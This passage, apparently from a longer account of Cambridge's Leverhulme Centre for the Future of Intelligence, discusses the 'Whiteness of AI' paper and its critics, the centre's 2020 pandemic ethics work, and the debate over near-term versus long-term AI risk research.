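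In a second experiment, 617 people saw scenes that included a human professional. The odds of choosing a robot that matched the professional's race were about six times higher when the professional fitted the stereotype for the job, as a White hospital worker did. Part of that gap would have existed without the pictures, since light robots were already popular for hospitals.

Intelligence fits the explanation less well. He and colleagues used an Asian tutor as their stereotypical case, because Americans often associate Asian people with academic ability. If intelligence alone determined the race of imagined machines, American films should probably have far more Asian-looking AIs.

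The third explanation is the most speculative. A main hope for AI is a life of ease, which for wealthy people has often depended on the work of poorer women of colour. Cave and Dihal suggest that White robot servants let White people imagine this life without those women. They point to advertisements for household robots, which show White middle-class families at leisure. But advertisers usually show the customers they hope to attract, which would also explain these pictures.

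Firms may also make robot servants white partly to avoid looking racist, which is a very different motive from wanting people of colour out of sight. Sparrow notes that in the 1930s the American company Westinghouse toured the country with Rastus, a robot with black rubber skin and cotton overalls that caricatured a Black sharecropper. A company that sold such a robot now would face outrage.

The second and third explanations are also hard to refute when combined, because almost any White robot fits one or the other. Under the second, a powerful robot is White because people associate power with Whiteness, and under the third, a servile one is White because its owners would rather not see servants of colour.

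### The suggested harms

Cave and Dihal suggest that pictures of White machines could cause three harms. They could strengthen the belief that intelligence is a White quality, and so affect who applies for jobs in AI and who gets them. They could place machines above people of colour in an imagined ranking, so that people trust a White-seeming system over a Black person who disputes its decision. They could also shift the debate about AI towards the worries of White professionals.

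All three are conjectures. Earlier research had shown that people tend to defer to automated decisions, but Cave and Dihal only "speculate" that they defer more when the machine seems White. They also cite work on how automated systems harm marginalised groups, but that harm is a problem whatever robots look like. On jobs, Cave and Dihal write in the paper that the perceived Whiteness of AI "could" make it harder for people of colour to advance in the field, while in the University of Cambridge press release Dihal said that it "will".

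Quillette replies that millions of people who are not White already work in AI, many of them in India and China. This counts against the paper's phrase "racially homogenous workforce", at least worldwide, but it is little help in judging whether pictures discourage Black applicants in Britain or the United States.

### Gender, casting and servants

Park (2021), in *More than Skin Deep*, agrees with much of the paper but thinks it neglects gender. Designers often model robots on daughters, wives and secretaries rather than on themselves. The maker of the humanoid robot Sophia based its features partly on Audrey Hepburn and his wife. Park describes the voices of assistants such as Siri and Alexa as soft, patient and female. Yet 14 of the 18 robots in the second image search look male, and several sit in the pose of Rodin's *Thinker*. Park argues that journalists and philosophers picture AI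 as a solitary male mind, while companies sell sociable female helpers.

She also points out that many White machines in films are neither clever nor powerful. Some are children, and others are obsolete and forgetful. She does not think more diverse casting would solve the problem either, because a Black actor can voice Darth Vader without changing the racial assumptions of *Star Wars*.

Cave and Dihal (2021), in *Race and AI*, reply that this variety is itself a privilege. White characters and White machines can be heroes, thugs or geniuses, while machines of other races get a few stereotyped parts. Their example is *Ex Machina* (2014). Ava, the White android, is eloquent and talks a man into letting her escape. Kyoko, who looks East Asian, is a mute servant who makes herself sexually available, and Jasmine, who is Black, has no head. The reply improves on the original claim because it is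 about the range of roles, which researchers could count across many films. It also means that Whiteness alone doesn't mark a machine as intelligent.

*Ex Machina* was an awkward choice for the 2020 paper, which included a picture of Ava but left out the other androids. A Hispanic actor, Oscar Isaac, plays the genius who builds them all. Ava covers her frame with parts from other androids, including an Asian one, and leaves the film's main White man locked in the building. The androids do form a racial ranking, as Cave and Dihal say, but the film is a poor example of technology as the creation of White people. Quillette also fairly criticises the paper for omitting the android Kyoko, but wrongly suggests that it ignores *Westworld* and the robot Pepper, both of which appear in its text.

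An obvious objection to the argument is that black robots would be about as open to complaint, since "robot" comes from a word for forced labour. Sparrow had already conceded that darker robots might be "similarly problematic". Sparrow's *Robotics has a race problem* is the source of what Cave and Dihal call the diversity dilemma, in which white robots leave out people of colour, but robots that look like people of colour may repeat the old link between race and servitude.

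They suggest three solutions. Designers can avoid making machines look human. Writers can address the stereotype directly, as in *Westworld*, where Maeve, a Black android, leads a revolt. Film-makers can give people of colour the powerful roles, as in *Outside the Wire* (2021), where Anthony Mackie plays a clever and morally complex android soldier.

This mostly answers the retort for films, because a writer can choose the robot's role. It helps much less with a hospital robot or voice assistant, which has to serve people whatever it looks or sounds like. Avoiding race seems the better option for these, and participants in the experiment by He and colleagues chose silver or teal about half the time. But avoiding race may have a drawback. Cave and Dihal cite a study in which people felt closer to chatbots that shared their race, and the effect was especially strong among Black participants.

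### Reception and later work

Hughes Hall's *the whiteness of ai*, a notice from Cave's Cambridge college, lists coverage of the paper by *The Independent*, *The Telegraph*, Sky, ITV and the BBC within days. The BBC World Service broadcast an item on 11 August. Its synopsis, in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *Whiteness in AI* (2020), repeats the warning about a racially homogenous workforce, so one of the paper's claims with the least evidence reached a wide audience.

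The work also contributed to Decolonising AI, the CFI initiative that Dihal led. Cave and Dihal saw their paper as a step towards its goal, because people have to notice the Whiteness of machines before they can question it. Better Images of AI, a free library of stock pictures, pursues a similar aim in a more practical way by offering alternatives to the usual humanoid robots and glowing brains. Dihal later co-wrote a guide for people who make or choose pictures of AI.

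Image generators now raise a similar problem. *What Does a Software Engineer Look Like?* (2025) reports that GPT-4 and Microsoft's Copilot mostly drew software engineers as male, White and light-skinned. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) reviews earlier audits in which generators drew too many White people and men for many occupations, and mostly men when asked for a "genius". These results fit the link between Whiteness and professional status, but they concern pictures of people rather than of AI. Researchers could test the second premise far better than two Google searches do by asking the same generators for thousands of pictures of AI and counting the results.

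## The pandemic and the balance between present harms and long-term risk

Covid-19 moved some of CFI's public work online and stopped some of it. CogX, the technology festival whose talks drew on the AI Narratives project, went virtual in 2020. According to REF 2021, its attendance was 44,000, up from over 20,000 visitors in 2019, although online and in-person attendance are hardly comparable. The narratives team had also contributed to *AI: More than Human*, an exhibition that drew 88,811 visitors to the Barbican in London. It later closed in Groningen because of Covid, but a Liverpool opening was still planned for 2020.

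Some work with industry went ahead. Alexa Hagerty ran six months of small-group discussions, readings and workshops on responsible innovation for people working in industry, ending with a panel on 17 June, according to *Research themes* from AI: Futures and Responsibility (AI:FAR), the programme that CFI shares with CSER. CFI does not seem to have published an account of how its own staff worked that year, but they did write about the pandemic.

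### Ethics with urgency

In 2020 governments and health services wanted to use AI to track the virus, diagnose patients and ration care. Ethical review of a new system normally takes time, so they seemed to face a choice between delaying a tool that might save lives and using it without review. In a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that June, Asaf Tzachor, Jess Whittlestone, Lalitha Sundaram and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued for faster review instead, which they called "ethics with urgency".

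CSER's *AI in a crisis needs ethics with urgency* (2020) lists three things that developers and officials need at a minimum: a quick way to anticipate risks, a way to make sure an AI system behaves as intended, and continuing independent oversight.

A contact-tracing app records which phones have been close together and warns people whose contacts test positive. Before launch, a small group could spend a few days working out who might lose from it, such as people without smartphones or workers who can't afford to stay at home after a false alarm. Engineers would check that the app estimates distance accurately on cheap phones as well as new ones. After launch, outsiders would need access to the app's records and enough authority to have it changed if, for example, the police began asking for the data.

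In *If AI is going to help us in a crisis*, Heaven (2020) reports that Whittlestone also wanted technical expertise at every level of AI development and use. She argued that AI would be quicker to deploy in an emergency if its makers had built ethics in from the start.

Whittlestone and Ó hÉigeartaigh returned to the subject with Stephen Cave, Rune Nyrup and Rafael Calvo in *Using AI ethically to tackle covid-19* (Cave and colleagues, 2021), written for a series in the medical journal *BMJ* that the World Health Organization had proposed. All except Calvo, of Imperial College London, gave CFI as their affiliation. They wrote that ethical processes in a pandemic should be "accelerated, but not abandoned", and organised the article around four principles that medicine already uses: doing good, avoiding harm, respecting people's autonomy and treating them justly.

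One of their examples of avoidable harm is software that helps hospitals decide which patients to treat first. Such a system optimizes only for the goal its designers set, and some systems predict only who is likely to die. Suppose one patient has a 10% risk of dying but will otherwise recover fully, while another has an 8% risk of dying and a 50% risk of being ill for years. The software ranks the first patient higher because it doesn't account for long covid. If the risk of lasting illness isn't correlated with the risk of death, a hospital that relies on the ranking could do more harm overall.

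Leading public health officials wanted Britain's contact-tracing app to collect data centrally, so that machine learning could help predict the spread of the disease. Legal and security experts wanted a decentralised system to protect privacy, and the UK eventually chose one. Better engineering would not have settled this dispute. Cave and colleagues thought reasonable people could disagree about which system to use, and that some groups had more cause than others to fear surveillance. They wanted officials to decide before a crisis whom they would consult and how, so that the public could later hold them to those commitments.

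It is less clear that ethics makes deployment faster. The argument is that people are more willing to use technology they trust. That argument is plausible for an app that needs millions of volunteers, but weaker for hospital software, which patients don't choose.

There is better evidence that haste was wasteful. *Ethics in the COVID-19 pandemic* (Ishmaev, Dennis and van den Hoven, 2021) describes mobile technologies that went from speculative proposal to abandoned project within months. The *BMJ* article cites a review of 145 models for predicting covid diagnoses, which found a high risk of statistical bias in every one. In December 2020 an algorithm at Stanford's medical centre put employees working from home ahead of those on covid wards for vaccination, and protests followed. A few minutes spent checking the top of the list would probably have revealed the problem. The University of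 Cambridge used this example when it publicised the *BMJ* article.

Other checks can't be rushed. Nobody can tell whether a diagnostic model works for an ethnic minority until hospitals have enough data on patients from that minority, and Hagerty warned that medical datasets tend to under-represent people who use health services less. Without enough data, a reviewer can only advise hospitals to wait, which is the delay that ethics with urgency was meant to prevent. Cave and colleagues accept that a crisis forces some trade-off, but they give no method for weighing a month's delay against the harm a flawed tool could do. Speed and care seem compatible mainly when the people and procedures are already in place, so the proposal was probably more useful for preparing for the next pandemic than for responding to this one.

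### Near-term and long-term issues

The pandemic papers were about systems already in use, but Whittlestone and Ó hÉigeartaigh also worked on much more advanced AI. Researchers commonly divided the field into near-term and long-term issues. Near-term issues are problems that AI causes now or will cause soon, such as biased algorithms and loss of privacy. Long-term issues are those expected from far more capable systems, or effects that would last very long, including threats to human survival. The researchers focused on each were sometimes hostile to each other. Those working on near-term issues thought talk of superintelligence distracted from real problems, while those working on long-term issues thought their problems mattered far more than any others.

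In *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2019) argued that it was a mistake to see the two kinds of concern as disconnected. The policies, collaborations and research directions people choose now could affect how they handle much more powerful systems later. People who work on present problems could also use the forecasts and contingency plans of those who look further ahead.

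In February 2018, CFI hosted a workshop on AI and security whose participants included OpenAI, DeepMind, Google and Microsoft. The University of Cambridge partly credits this workshop and CFI's work on the dangers of an AI race for the charter that OpenAI published that April, which mentions the importance of avoiding competitive races. If so, an ordinary policy workshop influenced a commitment about very advanced AI. But OpenAI may have reached the same view without CFI, and a charter doesn't stop a company from racing.

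*Beyond Near- and Long-Term* (Prunkl and Whittlestone, 2020) questioned the distinction between near-term and long-term AI issues. Whittlestone wrote the paper with Carina Prunkl of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and it appeared at a conference in February 2020. They noticed that people used the two terms inconsistently, even within a single definition. One career guide, for instance, defined near-term issues by when they arise and long-term issues by how advanced the AI is. Prunkl and Whittlestone proposed four separate scales instead. The table applies these scales to a government that installs facial recognition cameras to enforce quarantine, the kind of measure that worried Cave and colleagues.

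| Dimension | What varies | Quarantine cameras |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | From current AI to much more advanced AI | Current AI |
| Impacts | From immediate effects to effects far in the future | Wrongful stops now; perhaps less political protest decades later, if the cameras stay |
| Certainty | From well-understood effects to speculative ones | Misidentification is well understood; the effect on protest is a guess |
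| Extremity | From effects of any size to very large ones only | Anything from a wasted afternoon to a government that nobody can remove |

Most people would call the cameras a near-term issue because the software already exists, and could then overlook the cameras' worst possible effect. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the field had neglected cases like this, in which present systems have lasting effects. One of their examples is injustice that current algorithms make permanent.

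They suggested that how certain and how extreme a problem is describes people's motives better than when it will occur. Someone who wants to prevent the largest harms usually has to tolerate speculation. The machine learning researcher Andrew Ng rejected such speculation, comparing worry about advanced AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. Researchers also disagree about how fast AI will improve, and about whether they owe more to people alive today than to future generations.

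The paper's main example of a misunderstanding is a 2016 dispute. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni used a survey to argue that experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, and that Nick Bostrom was therefore wrong to see it as a threat to humanity. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on when superhuman AI would arrive. Prunkl and Whittlestone blamed the idea of two opposed camps for such misunderstandings.

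A reviewer who assessed AI safety organisations for donors in December 2020 was not persuaded, and pointed out that the ordinary label would have helped Etzioni, because anyone who thinks of Bostrom as a "long-term" thinker already knows that he is not predicting superintelligence next year. This is a fair criticism of the example. But the two labels still fit the quarantine cameras badly, and the four scales make it easier to say what a disagreement is about. Nobody seems to have tested whether researchers who use the scales misunderstand one another less.

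Prunkl and Whittlestone also placed research groups on a chart of capabilities against impacts. They put the AI Now Institute in New York firmly in the corner for current systems and immediate effects. The Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford dealt mostly with the long-term effects of both current and advanced systems. CFI covered a much wider range of the chart than either. Whittlestone was describing her own employer here, and the chart shows the range of a group's interests but not how much effort it put into each.

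The two authors placed their work between the camps, studying the medium- and long-term effects of AI that exists or is not far off. The University of Cambridge's *Why the AI impacts ecosystem must move beyond ‘near-term’ and ‘long-term’*, an undated essay, makes a fuller case for this. It argues that people who study only present problems tend to react after the damage is done, as they did with racial bias in software that rates prisoners for parole. It also argues that a focus on human-level AI alone makes it hard to say what anyone should do today. The essay recommends looking 5 to 15 years ahead, when the effects of AI should be near enough to predict but not yet too entrenched to change.

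### What CFI produced in 2020

CFI's work that year ranged from present harms to long-term risk. The book on AI narratives, the paper on race and the pandemic articles were at one end, and *Canaries in Technology Mines* was at the other. For that paper, Whittlestone worked with Cremer, of the Future of Humanity Institute, to look for early warnings of transformative AI. They had experts draw diagrams of which advances depend on which others. An advance that many others depend on is a good "canary", because progress on it could soon lead to progress on the others. The paper won the best paper award at a workshop on evaluating AI progress that Ó hÉigeartaigh had co-organised.

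Other projects are harder to classify. *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* analysed the AI literature to match safety problems with the techniques they arise from. It found that safety papers about a technique tend to peak after the technique does, which suggests that safety research arrives late. The Animal-AI tests, from a CFI team led by the philosopher Marta Halina, compared AI systems with simple animals. Developers received a virtual arena and a list of the abilities being tested, but no particular task to train for, so a system had to cope with the unexpected. The tests measured current systems, but they are also relevant to how close AI is to general intelligence.

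*Towards Trustworthy AI*, a report by researchers from many institutions, described how AI developers can prove that they keep their promises, for example through outside audits. Such methods would help with both biased hiring tools and systems that could threaten human survival.

CFI and CSER shared much of this work, as the authors' main affiliations show. The table leaves out co-authors from elsewhere.

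| Work | Mainly CFI | Worked across both | Mainly CSER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics with urgency | | Whittlestone, Ó hÉigeartaigh | Tzachor, Sundaram |
| *Canaries in Technology Mines* | | Whittlestone | |
| *AI Paradigms and AI Safety* | Hernández-Orallo | Whittlestone, Ó hÉigeartaigh | Avin |
| Animal-AI tests | Crosby, Halina | | |
| *Towards Trustworthy AI* | | Ó hÉigeartaigh | Avin, Belfield |

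Whittlestone, Ó hÉigeartaigh or both contributed to all the work described here except the Animal-AI tests, so the range of CFI's work depended heavily on two people it shared with CSER.

The donor review concluded that CFI worked mainly on near-term issues and did some long-term work. Of the eight CFI papers that the reviewer considered most relevant to AI safety, five were tagged as near-term AI, including "The Whiteness of AI". The overall judgement seems right, but the review understated CFI's long-term work because the reviewer listed each paper under its first author's institution. *Canaries in Technology Mines* and the paper by Prunkl and Whittlestone therefore both counted towards Oxford.

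The same review included a more flattering figure for CFI, which had the third most citations from 2016 to 2020 in a database of research on the safety of transformative AI, counting work on forecasting, governance and strategy rather than technical safety. The compilers split the credit for each paper equally among the organisations behind it. They warned that citations measure how much people discuss a paper, not how important it is, and that papers close to near-term topics can attract a wider audience. CFI's breadth may therefore have helped its ranking. The citations show that other researchers were reading CFI's work, but do not show whether it reduced any risk.

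The best argument for breadth is that some questions need both people who study present harms and people who study long-term risk. A study of audits benefits from someone who knows how companies behave now and someone who has thought about what a much more capable system could hide. Breadth also gave CFI contacts in government and industry before long-term risk was a mainstream concern. Nobody knew in 2020 which problems would matter most, so it made some sense to work on a range of them.

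CFI's grant left little money for each project, and long-term work had fewer specialists to begin with. Researchers who worked on contact tracing in the summer of 2020 had less time for advanced AI. A donor who cared only about human survival could reasonably have preferred a more specialised group. But the Leverhulme Trust had given CFI a general remit, and specialists in existential risk already worked next door at CSER. The small number of people connecting work on present harms with work on long-term risk was a more serious weakness than the number of projects CFI ran.

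### The divide since 2020

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found a similar dependence on a few people across the field. They collected 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics from twelve conference series between 2020 and 2025, and sorted them by keywords. About 45% of the papers used only safety terms, 46% used only ethics terms and 9.5% used both. Most collaborations (83.1%) were between authors on the same side. Just 5% of papers provided more than 85% of the links between safety and ethics.

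The 83.1% may overstate the divide. Roytburg and Miller classed 51% of authors with at least two papers as mixed, because their papers, taken together, used terms from both sides. Yet the percentages for safety authors (73.5%), ethics authors (68.2%) and all authors together fit exactly if the calculation had only two groups, so Roytburg and Miller seem either to have left out the mixed authors or to have assigned each of them to a side. Many researchers apparently touch on both subjects, even if they seldom write with people from the other side.

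Some critics think the problem is one of principle. Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025), in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, call the two perspectives "structurally at odds". They object to longtermism, the view that effects on the far future should dominate decisions. On that view, if preventing extinction would save trillions of future lives, even a 1% chance of success outweighs almost any present injustice.

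This is a strong objection to that way of calculating, but it doesn't apply to everyone who works on advanced AI. Someone can worry about losing control of AI because it would kill people who are alive now. Loi and colleagues say they take long-term risks seriously, and that work on the two kinds of problem could in theory inform each other.

Other writers have looked for ways for people to cooperate without settling their philosophical disagreements. *Bridging the gap*, which Matthijs Maas co-wrote and finished while at CSER, proposes borrowing the legal idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same rule for different reasons. For example, one person might support a law requiring outside audits of AI systems because audits could catch racial bias, and another because they could catch deception. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Anticipatory AI Ethics*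 responds to the complaint that thinking ahead feeds hype and distracts from present harms. It proposes considering only futures that people can understand reasonably well from what they know about AI and society now, which is close to the middle ground that Whittlestone recommended.

The technology has since moved towards that middle ground. AI:FAR now concentrates on powerful general-purpose AI systems and the companies that build them. The same model can give biased medical advice to one person and help another plan a cyberattack, so researchers can no longer use how advanced a system is to decide whether it is a matter of present harms or long-term risk. The conference data suggest that researchers' habits of collaboration have changed more slowly.
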